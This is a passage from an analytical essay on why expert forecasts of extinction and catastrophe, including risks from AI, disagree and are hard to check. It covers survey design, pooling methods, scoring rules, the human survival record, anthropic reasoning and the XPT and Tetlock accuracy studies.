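Karger and colleagues recommend tree diagrams that take forecasters through the events leading to a catastrophe. Breaking a forecast into steps may reduce anchoring, but each step still needs a number, and people may fall back on something near 50%. In 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies out to 1.6%. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to ignore how the stages were connected. A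 candidate who has survived the first four is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be higher than 50%.

### Treating ignorance as a probability of a few percent

Some people arrive at 5% without any anchor. titotal imagines asking a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a caldera-forming eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, feels that 99% confidence in anything would be arrogant, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 0.007%, so the friend's answer is about 700 times too high.

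The friend's rule fails when he applies it to many disasters. If he gave 5% to each of 30 unfamiliar and unrelated disasters, he would have to accept a 79% chance that at least one would happen within 50 years. A person can know very little about an event and still have good reason to think it improbable, because most of the specific disasters anyone could name will not happen in a given 50-year period.

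This criticism applies more to some dangers than to others. Geologists can estimate how often Yellowstone erupts, but nobody has a comparable record for machines more capable than people. Someone who says 5% for AI may be making the friend's mistake, or may have arguments that raise the probability well above that of an arbitrary disaster. titotal also gives specific reasons in his own example of a justified low estimate. He puts the chance that someone will deliberately steer an asteroid into the Earth this century below 1 in 10,000, because few people want to kill everyone, the project would need many collaborators, and the Earth is a small target.

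Survey forms can cause similar errors. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers to divide 100% among several possible long-run outcomes of advanced AI, and the median for "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5%. A respondent who thought the worst outcome had a one-in-a-million chance would have had to enter 0.0001% and make the other answers add up to 99.9999%. Many people would round to 0% or 1% instead. Rounding to 1% would multiply their estimate by 10,000, and rounding to 0% would record the outcome as impossible when they only thought it extremely unlikely.

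### What counts as a catastrophe

People can also seem far more worried than others because they answered a question about a milder event than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT project's survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, so the experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030, assuming that governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

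The XPT's AI experts had put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, about 60 times lower. But the XPT's threshold for a global catastrophe was around 800 million deaths, while the MIT panel's was one million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy or privacy. The COVID-19 pandemic killed enough people to pass the MIT threshold many times over, but far too few to reach the XPT's.

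Even within the MIT panel, two experts who gave the same number may have had different disasters in mind. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten areas of harm, from physical injury to toxic content, and an outcome could be catastrophic in any of them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that the thresholds may not be equally severe. The financial threshold looks by far the easiest to reach, since equating $100 billion with a million deaths values each life at only $100,000. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line.

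Readers also cannot combine the 24 answers into a total, because the categories overlap. For example, a biological weapon designed with the help of AI could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but that calculation doesn't work for overlapping categories.

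Conditions built into a question also affect the answer. Organisers of an event at Harvard in March 2026 asked the audience how likely AI was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment if its development continued unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of 50% among 89 people before the event began. The audience had chosen to come, which probably explains much of that figure. But the question also included outcomes that people could survive and ruled out futures in which governments step in.

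### Turning many answers into one

Anyone who wants a single number from a panel must choose whose answers to use and how to combine them. Saeri and colleagues say the XPT's forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly 3%. That is the median for the AI experts, while the median for the superforecasters was 0.38%.

The choice of formula can matter even more. Suppose five people give extinction probabilities of 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 5% and 30%. The median is the middle answer, 0.4%. The arithmetic mean is 7.1%. A third method converts each probability $p_i$ to odds, $p_i/(1-p_i)$, takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability:

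$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

For these five people, the result is about 0.16%. A newspaper could therefore report the panel's view as 7%, 0.4% or 0.16% without making an arithmetic error.

The mean makes sense for someone who thinks one of the five answers is right but has no idea which. She should give each answer a weight of one fifth, and she cannot ignore a 20% chance that the true risk is 30%. The drawback is that the most worried person's answer accounts for 6 of the 7.1 percentage points. If he changed it to 60%, the mean would rise to 13.1%, but if the other four all changed theirs to zero, it would only fall to 6%.

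In a large survey, the median protects against typing errors, jokes and misunderstandings. It stays at 0.4% whether the most worried person says 30% or 99%, so it can also hide a minority with strong grounds for alarm.

The geometric mean of odds treats a disagreement between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 as about as large as one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. It also gives the same result whether people pool their answers before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose all five people learn something that multiplies their odds of extinction by ten. With the geometric mean, the group's estimate rises to 1.5% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, it rises to 43% if they pool first and 24% if they update first.

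The geometric mean is sensitive to very low answers. A single answer of zero makes the whole result zero, however worried everyone else is. If the least worried of the five had written 0.0000001% instead of 0.0001%, the median and the arithmetic mean would hardly have changed, but the geometric mean would have fallen from 0.16% to 0.04%. People's choice between such small numbers may depend more on the form's design than on their views about extinction, so using the geometric mean requires careful elicitation.

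Some statisticians would not average single-number forecasts at all. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) examined expert forecasts with known outcomes from several fields. He found that their errors had very fat tails, meaning that huge errors were common enough to dominate an average. His simulations show that such averages may never converge as the number of forecasts grows. Adding experts or making the panel more diverse made the results worse.

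This warning applies more directly to forecasts without an upper limit, such as the number of people AI will kill, than to probabilities of extinction. No probability can exceed 100%, so the arithmetic mean of a large enough sample will be stable. But the XPT's groups of experts were small, and in a small group one or two high answers can move the mean a long way.

Cooke recommends asking each expert for a probability distribution, which assigns probabilities across the whole range of possible outcomes, and pooling these distributions. He finds that larger and more diverse panels do help when experts answer this way. Karger and colleagues suggest collecting distributions for catastrophic risks by asking a forecaster what number of deaths has a 50% chance of being exceeded, then a 1% chance, then a 0.1% chance. Extinction would be at the far end of her answers, and she would have to make its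 probability consistent with what she believes about smaller disasters.

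## Why can outcomes and past data not settle the dispute?

People who disagree about ordinary events can wait to see who was right. This works badly for rare events, even those that would leave plenty of people alive to check the result, because both sides expect that the event will not happen.

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a long list of possible accidents a 0.1% chance, and another gives each a 1% chance. When an accident fails to happen, the result fits the lower forecast slightly better, since the first forecaster had given it a probability of 99.9% and the second 99%. Statisticians call the ratio of these two numbers, 1.009, a likelihood ratio. If the accidents are independent of each other, the ratios multiply, and the evidence favours 0.1% by 20 to 1 after $n$ uneventful questions, where

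$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.99}\right)^{n} = 20, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 20}{\ln(0.999/0.99)} \approx 331$$

Someone who started undecided between the two forecasts would by then be 95% sure that 0.1% was the better one. A single accident would undo most of this progress. An accident is ten times as likely under the higher forecast, so it would cancel the evidence from about 254 questions without one.

For small probabilities, $n$ is roughly 3 divided by the difference between the forecasts. Distinguishing a forecast of one in a million from one of one in 100,000 would therefore take about 330,000 questions on which the event did not happen. A tenfold error in the XPT superforecasters' one-in-a-million estimate for extinction from AI by 2030 would be practically impossible to detect this way.

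Even 331 is usually too few, because real questions are rarely independent. If 331 banks all survive the year, it may be because the economy was strong, and a financial crisis could make dozens of them fail together. The banks therefore provide much less evidence than 331 unrelated accidents would. The problem is worse for a question about the whole world, since there is only one world to observe.

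### Why scores teach forecasters so little about rare events

A forecaster who says 0.1% when the true chance of an event is 1% adds only $(0.01 - 0.001)^2 = 0.000081$ to her expected Brier penalty. Saying 60% when the true chance is 70% adds 0.01, over 120 times as much. A forecaster who wants a better Brier score therefore has much more to gain from improving her 60% forecasts than from correcting tenfold errors in her very low ones.

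The logarithmic score treats the two mistakes much more equally. Saying 0.1% when the true chance is 1% adds

$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.001} + 0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.014$$

to the expected penalty, while saying 60% in place of 70% adds about 0.022. This is why Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for existential risks.

Changing the formula can increase the penalty for a wrong forecast, but it doesn't make rare events happen more often. If 100 independent questions each concern an event with a true probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. In that case, under either formula, a forecaster who said 0.1% every time scores better than one who said 1%. If the first forecaster answers ten such questions a year, she has to wait about seven years for an even chance of seeing at least one event. Until one happens, she scores better on every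 question than the forecaster who gave the correct probability. When one does happen, she can reasonably attribute it to bad luck.

Karger and colleagues propose training in simulated worlds, where forecasters could practise with probabilities below 1%. A simulation can produce outcomes quickly, so people might at least learn what such numbers mean. But the skill would have to carry over to questions about nuclear war or AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a century of research has shown that training in one subject rarely improves performance in another.

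### What survival to 2100 would show

For extinction, there is only one question to score. If humanity is still here in 2100, the likelihood ratio favouring the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI over the AI experts' 3% will be

$$\frac{0.9962}{0.97} \approx 1.03$$

A historian who had been undecided between the two groups would move from 50% to 50.7% in favour of the superforecasters. To favour them by 20 to 1, she would need to watch about 112 independent Earths reach 2100 safely.

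Even when forecasts differ widely, survival is only weak evidence for the lower one. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% in a sceptical group and 20% in a concerned group. A century without such a catastrophe would favour the sceptics by a factor of 0.9988/0.80, or about 1.25, and would raise the undecided historian's confidence in the sceptics from 50% to about 55%. It would do little to discredit the concerned group, whose forecast gave that outcome an 80% chance.

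If humanity survives, that counts against a forecast that gave extinction a probability of $p$ by a factor of at most $1/(1-p)$, and the factor is that large only in comparison with a forecast that gave extinction no chance. Survival therefore can't count 20 to 1 against any forecast below 95%. Extinction from AI would be stronger evidence, favouring the AI experts over the superforecasters by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be left to learn from it. A global catastrophe is easier to learn from because most people could survive it. If AI caused one by 2100, that would favour the AI experts by nearly 6 to 1.

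High estimates for short periods are easier to test. titotal shows a set of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within about five years, the highest of which is 1 in 10. Five years without extinction would be evidence against that estimate, by 1.11 to 1, relative to a forecast of negligible risk. That is weak evidence, but on a logarithmic scale it is about four times as much as survival to 2100 would provide about the XPT's two medians. If a forecaster gave a 10% chance every year, the evidence against them would reach almost 3 to 1 after ten safe years and 20 to 1 after 29.

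Paul Christiano has also warned of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. If he meant 60%, three years without a takeover would favor a forecaster who saw almost no danger over him by 2.5 to 1. If he meant 10%, the ratio would be only 1.11 to 1.

Most people who worry about extinction expect the danger later, so the next few years will hardly test their forecasts. If humanity survives to 2030, that will favour the XPT's superforecasters over its AI experts by a likelihood ratio of 1.0002 to 1. Researchers could judge forecasters by questions that resolve sooner, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the XPT's short-run questions had almost no correlation with views about long-run risk.

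### What humanity's long survival rules out

If the coming decades will provide so little evidence, the distant past might provide more. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and a high yearly risk of extinction would make such a long run very unlikely. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this observation into a limit on natural risks. They assumed a constant extinction rate $\mu$, so that the probability of surviving for $t$ years is

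$$P(T \ge t) = e^{-\mu t}$$

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural risk of human extinction is very probably below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Humans would have had only a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years at the first rate, and about one chance in a million at the second. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the 1-in-87,000 limit to 1 in 870,000.

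The method covers hazards nobody has thought of, since an unknown danger would have killed our ancestors as surely as a known one, and it doesn't require a separate estimate for each hazard. The table shows the results for different records of survival, all using the 10% standard. The last row applies the same formula to the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons.

| Record of survival | Highest yearly risk not ruled out | Same risk over the period from 2026 to 2100 |
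|---|---|---|
| *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 0.009% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 0.09% |
| Humans with nuclear weapons, 81 years | 1 in 35 | 88% |

The XPT groups' shared estimate for natural hazards, about 0.004%, is just under half of the strictest limit. The survival record does not set a useful limit for nuclear weapons, because 81 years of survival is compatible even with the view that nuclear war will probably kill everyone by 2100. The record for advanced AI is even shorter.

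Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their limits against other evidence. The highest extinction rate they cite for typical mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well below 1 in 87,000 a year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. A low risk of extinction is also compatible with frequent volcanic eruptions, because humans can survive even very large ones. By a recent estimate, these happen about every 17,000 years, more often than the limits would allow if each one wiped out humanity. But archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe eruption of the past two million years, that of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago.

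These limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. *Extinction of the human species* cites a warning by the risk researcher Seth Baum that the limits leave out the fragility of modern civilisation. For example, a government might mistake a small asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack, and air travel could carry a disease to places it would never have reached before. The old record still has some use in these cases. Anyone who thinks a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must explain how modern conditions have raised the risk to at least 14 times the highest annual rate that 200,000 years of survival allows.

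Researchers can learn more from the short nuclear record by counting near misses. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* uses documented close calls to model how long a civilisation survives with nuclear weapons on high alert. It estimates a yearly risk of disaster of roughly 0.1% to 1%, which amounts to a 7% to 52% chance by 2100. The paper concludes that too few years have passed since the Cold War to tell much about the present level of risk. Researchers also have to convert each close call into a probability, and they can disagree about how close it was.

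Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do this conversion for the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy thought the odds of war were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 leads to extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. They use this as a reason to think human-made risks exceed natural ones. The conclusion is plausible, but the one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption about how often a nuclear war would leave no survivors, which is what the XPT's forecasters disagreed about.

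### Extrapolating from terrorist attacks to extinction

Another approach uses small disasters, which are common, to estimate the frequency of large ones. Terrorism is a favourable case because the records are so extensive. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They found that the death tolls of the larger attacks fit a power law, in which the share of attacks that kill at least $x$ people is proportional to

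$$x^{-(\alpha - 1)}$$

For attacks with ten or more deaths, they estimated $\alpha$ at 2.4, with an error of about 0.1. Attacks that kill at least 100 people are therefore about 25 times as rare as attacks that kill at least 10, and the same ratio holds between 1,000 deaths and 100. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

Clauset and Woodard tested whether the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, were a freak event. They removed those attacks from the data, drew many random samples from the rest and fitted a curve to each. They estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack that large during the period the data covered. The attacks were therefore not very surprising, although they killed almost six times as many people as the next largest attack.

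titotal extended the line to the entire human population. The result was a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years, and he advises readers not to take it very seriously. The recorded attacks cover about three orders of magnitude, from a few deaths to a few thousand. Going from 3,000 deaths to 8 billion requires more than six further orders of magnitude.

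A small error in the slope becomes a large one over that distance. If $\alpha$ is 2.5 instead of 2.4, a difference within Clauset and Woodard's margin of error, an attack that kills at least ten people becomes about eight times less likely to kill everyone. titotal notes that $\alpha$ varied between 1.5 and 3 over the years of the study. At 1.5, about one in 28,000 attacks with ten or more deaths would end humanity. At 3, it would be one in 640 quadrillion.

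The line may also not be straight. titotal calculates that a very slight downward curve would make extinction at least 1,000 times less likely, and the data can't rule out such a curve. Clauset and Woodard compared the power law with two alternatives that bend downwards, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, and found no statistically significant difference in how well they fitted. A bend that starts only above 3,000 deaths would not show up in the data. Choosing the wrong curve makes a modest difference to the estimate for an attack the size of 11 September, because that estimate stays close to the recorded attacks, but it could change the estimate for extinction enormously.

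The calculation also assumes that all attacks come from a single process. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that statisticians who discussed the work questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent draws from the same distribution. Clauset and Woodard had some grounds for the assumption, since the pattern held across different weapons and through large changes in world politics. But guns and bombs like those in the records could not kill everyone, however many were used. An attack that killed everyone would probably need something like an engineered pathogen, and forty years of bombings contain little information about who might build one.

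There are far too few recorded deaths from AI to fit a reliable curve. titotal expects that a similar exercise would give a very low probability of extinction, but would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people worry about. Asteroids are the most promising subject, because astronomers can estimate how often large ones arrive. But he points out that there is no record for estimating whether humans would manage to deflect one.

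### Can survivors trust their own history?

A further objection to all these uses of the past is that people can only study a history in which humans survived. They would find no human extinction in it, however likely it had been. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes survivors underestimate the risk of the worst disasters.

In their example, an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening during a million years of human evolution, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, about 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also live on the 500 planets without an eruption, making 550 inhabited planets. An eruption would have happened on 50 of these, or one in 11. The true chance is one in two, so an estimate based on the histories of inhabited planets would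 be too low by a factor of 5.5.

This factor is larger for deadlier events. If nobody can survive an event, no inhabited planet has one in its past, and Ćirković and colleagues say people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history. They think the problem affects estimates of how often asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares occur, to the extent that scientists rely on traces left on Earth. For asteroids, astronomers can avoid the problem by using telescopes to count the dangerous ones instead of relying on the record of past impacts.

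Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the argument. He agrees that survivors tend to have quiet histories, but he thinks their survival is also evidence that the world is safe, and that the two effects cancel. To see how, suppose the people on a second set of planets don't know whether they live in a dangerous universe, where each planet has a 50% chance of an eruption, or a quiet one, where the chance is 10%.

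| Outcome on 1,000 planets | Dangerous universe | Quiet universe |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, humans survive | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, nobody survives | 450 | 90 |

A woman who finds no eruption in her planet's past might reason that the same is true of 91% of inhabited planets in the dangerous universe (500 of 550) and 99% in the quiet one (900 of 910). If she began by thinking the two universes equally likely, she would now be only 52% confident that hers is quiet. Thomas would say she should also consider that people are more likely to survive in the quiet universe, where 910 planets remain inhabited rather than 550. Once she includes this, she compares 900 planets with 500, and her confidence rises to 64%. She would have reached the same 64% by ignoring selection and comparing the 90% chance of no eruption in the quiet universe with the 50% chance in the dangerous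 one.

Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues attend to the quiet records and neglect the evidence from survival, though he admits he finds their exact position unclear. He asks readers to imagine Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill studies Earth's geology, finds few eruptions and concludes that they are rare. Nobody would accuse her of a selection error. Jack knows everything about Earth that Jill knows, and Thomas sees no reason for Jack's estimate to change just because he is Jack.

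An obvious reply is that Jack is like someone fishing with a wide-meshed net, who learns nothing about small fish from failing to catch any. Thomas answers that this depends on why the net has large holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, Jack's existence after many generations is evidence that fatal eruptions are not common, because it would have been unlikely if they were.

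The disagreement is about how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers have not settled. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes two common rules. The self-indication assumption counts a person's existence as evidence for any theory that made it more likely. This supports Thomas's answer, but it also favours theories that predict a universe full of people, because any given person is more likely to exist in one. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if she had been picked at random from a larger group of observers, which raises the question of which group to use.

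The answer for the woman on the quiet planet depends on which group of people she compares herself with. Suppose all 1,000 planets exist and share the same chance of eruption. If she compares herself only with the people alive on them now, she should be 52% confident that the universe is quiet. If she also includes an equally large generation that lived on every planet before any eruption, her confidence should be 59%. Brewer and colleagues propose a rule that combines the probability that a person with her exact memories exists with the probability of picking her at random. They argue that the choice of comparison group does not affect the important conclusions as long as the group is large enough for the question.

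Thomas's side seems stronger, mainly because it is hard to say what Jack knows about volcanoes that Jill doesn't. But the dispute matters less for extinction forecasts than the factor of 5.5 suggests. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how their limits would change if early humans had to survive for a long time before anyone could study the past. In their simplest model, the limits rose by less than a factor of two. If extinction rates had been very high, the few species that produced scientists would mostly have done so early, and those scientists would have found that their species had a short history. The limits failed only if science needed a long and almost fixed period to develop, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider implausible. Thomas thinks no correction is necessary even then.

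The two approaches also give similar answers about disasters that would destroy the Earth outright, such as a collapse of the vacuum of space. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) did not count the Earth's survival as evidence and used its late formation instead. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before a disaster could prevent it. They found, with 95% confidence, that the average time between disasters is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas counts survival as evidence and gets at least 4.5 billion years, so both approaches imply a tiny risk by 2100.

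The selection effect nearly disappears for nuclear war, because most people who fear a nuclear catastrophe expect someone to survive it. The XPT nuclear experts' medians imply about a 7% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would end in extinction. Even if Ćirković and colleagues are right, a history without nuclear catastrophes would then understate the risk by a factor of 1.08 at most, far less than the uncertainty from having only 81 years of data.

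## Does accuracy on near-term questions show whom to believe about 2100?

Forecasts of extinction can't be checked against outcomes or history, but it may still be possible to test the forecasters on questions with known answers. If those who did best on such questions also agreed about extinction, their estimate would deserve more weight than other people's. The XPT allows this comparison because it included questions about the next few years as well as about 2100. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported how participants had done on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. These covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI.

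Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The tournament's most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 57th, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

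Individual participants did no better than two rules that require no knowledge of the subject, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average participant to the 84th percentile. The median did not beat trend extrapolation, though there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. Taking a median helps when overestimates offset underestimates, but it can't remove an error that nearly everyone makes, such as the large one these participants made about AI.

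### Errors about AI and climate technology

The table shows the probability that each group assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
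| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were closer on all four questions. The four results are far from independent, since they all depended on how fast language models improved, so together they may be little stronger evidence than one of the ratios alone. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply and favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

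Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did so by more. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The superforecasters had predicted 32 times as much, and the experts 60 times as much.

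The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. AI changed even faster than the experts expected, and climate technology changed much more slowly. This may be why the two groups had such similar overall scores despite making different mistakes.

The AI results give some reason to trust the experts about the speed of AI progress, but less reason to trust them about extinction. Even when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' median probability of extinction was six times the superforecasters', so the groups also disagree about what happens after AGI arrives, which benchmarks can't test.

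Forecasters have underestimated AI progress on some benchmarks and predicted it closely on others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, between 2021 and 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks such as MATH. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a more favourable picture of later forecasts. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast for 2025 was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasts for most of the other benchmarks were also fairly close, though the median for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench was 20 percentage points too low.

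### Accuracy and estimates of long-run risk

The institute divided the XPT's participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. More accurate participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

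This makes a strong relationship unlikely, but the study could have missed a moderate one. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to count as significant. Scores on 38 questions also reflect luck as well as skill, which weakens any correlation between skill and something else. If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation $\rho$ between skill and long-run estimates would appear, on average, as

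$$r = \rho\sqrt{0.25} = \frac{\rho}{2}$$

A true correlation of 0.3 would then show up as about 0.15, and a study of this size would fail to detect it about half the time. The one-quarter figure is only an illustration, but 38 questions with related outcomes can't measure skill very precisely.

The participants may also have differed little in skill, since nearly all were proven forecasters or specialists. People who expect little change would have scored better on questions about events that didn't happen and worse on questions about AI benchmarks. These effects could have cancelled out, leaving almost no correlation between accuracy and estimates for 2100 even if that outlook strongly affected the estimates.

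Including the public widens the range of forecasting skill, but estimates of extinction risk don't consistently rise or fall with accuracy. The public's median for extinction from AI, 2% when given as a percentage, lies between those of two much more accurate groups. Within the tournament, the experts expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters and saw more danger. The public seems to expect slower progress, yet to see more danger than the superforecasters do. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the public expected AI to score 50% on FrontierMath by 2030, while experts expected 75%. They also found that members of the public who had been accurate in other studies did not systematically expect more or less AI progress than those who had been inaccurate. That comparison did not cover extinction, and the public's 2% is unreliable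 because its answers about extinction depended so heavily on the form in which they were given.

Scores on many more questions would reduce the role of luck. AI systems can answer far more questions than people can, and the institute has announced that several models are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. Good Judgment, the company that recruits superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the test compares new models with human forecasts from 2024. Even excellent accuracy about next year's events would not be enough reason by itself to trust a forecaster's estimate for 2100.

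The two sides also tend not to differ much on the available questions. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed considerably more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. If two people both expect AI to win a mathematics medal in the same year, the result can't help anyone choose between their estimates of extinction risk.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

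Longer-range forecasts would be a better guide, but they are scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a properly designed experiment on them takes at least ten years to produce results. Philip Tetlock, however, had asked specialists and other well-educated forecasters in 1988 and 1997 about events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 all of these questions had answers.

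In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these forecasts on two subjects that change slowly: which countries would test nuclear weapons and declare that they had them, and which borders would move through secession, war or negotiation.

Expertise helped with forecasts about nuclear weapons. Specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-specialists (lower is better). They also did better than a rule that used the actual frequency of changes in nuclear status, which nobody could have known in advance. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, which was not a significant difference.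 As forecasts looked further ahead, errors about borders also grew about 2.5 times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons.

The nuclear result is encouraging, but it depends on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. A companion paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports how well the 25-year forecasts separated countries that became declared nuclear powers from those that did not. In a random pair of forecasts, one about each kind of country, specialists gave the higher probability to the country that became a nuclear power 97% of the time, and generalists 89%. The paper suggests that the questions were fairly easy and the forecasters unusually good. The list included both Sweden and Pakistan, which most people could have ranked without special training.

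Tetlock and colleagues stress other weaknesses. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The study shows that some forecasts can be useful after 25 years, but it provides little evidence about very small probabilities.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table gives the average estimates. If the risk stayed constant, a 10-year estimate of $f$ would imply a chance of $1-(1-f)^{t/10}$ over $t$ years, and the last two rows show this chance for each group.

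| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Other forecasters | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Specialists, if the risk stayed constant | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Others, if the risk stayed constant | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

No nuclear war happened between 1997 and 2022, so the specialists' lower estimates scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same estimates as each other for the chance of a nuclear war by 2047 and by 2097. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that the specialists' better record can't reduce our uncertainty about those longer periods, because trusting them more would hardly change the estimate.

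Some of this agreement may come from poor arithmetic. The specialists' answer for a century matches a constant risk, but the other forecasters' answer is far below the 75% that a constant risk would give from their own 10-year estimate. They may have expected the risk to fall, or not realised how quickly a yearly risk adds up. The comparison is rough, since averaging people with different views makes the constant-risk figures too high. Still, two groups can give the same number for 2097 without agreeing about the danger.

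The specialists' better score on nuclear war also depends on a single outcome. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, so the specialists would have looked like the worse forecasters.

People's general views of nuclear deterrence predicted their 100-year estimates much better than their expertise did. In a group of 34, those who thought deterrence was fragile gave higher chances of war, with a correlation of 0.77. But these views had no correlation with their forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and their expectations of war had no significant correlation with those forecasts either. Accuracy about proliferation therefore gave little information about someone's beliefs about war, much as accuracy on the XPT's short-run questions gave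 little about beliefs on extinction.

### How expectations of AI have changed since 2025

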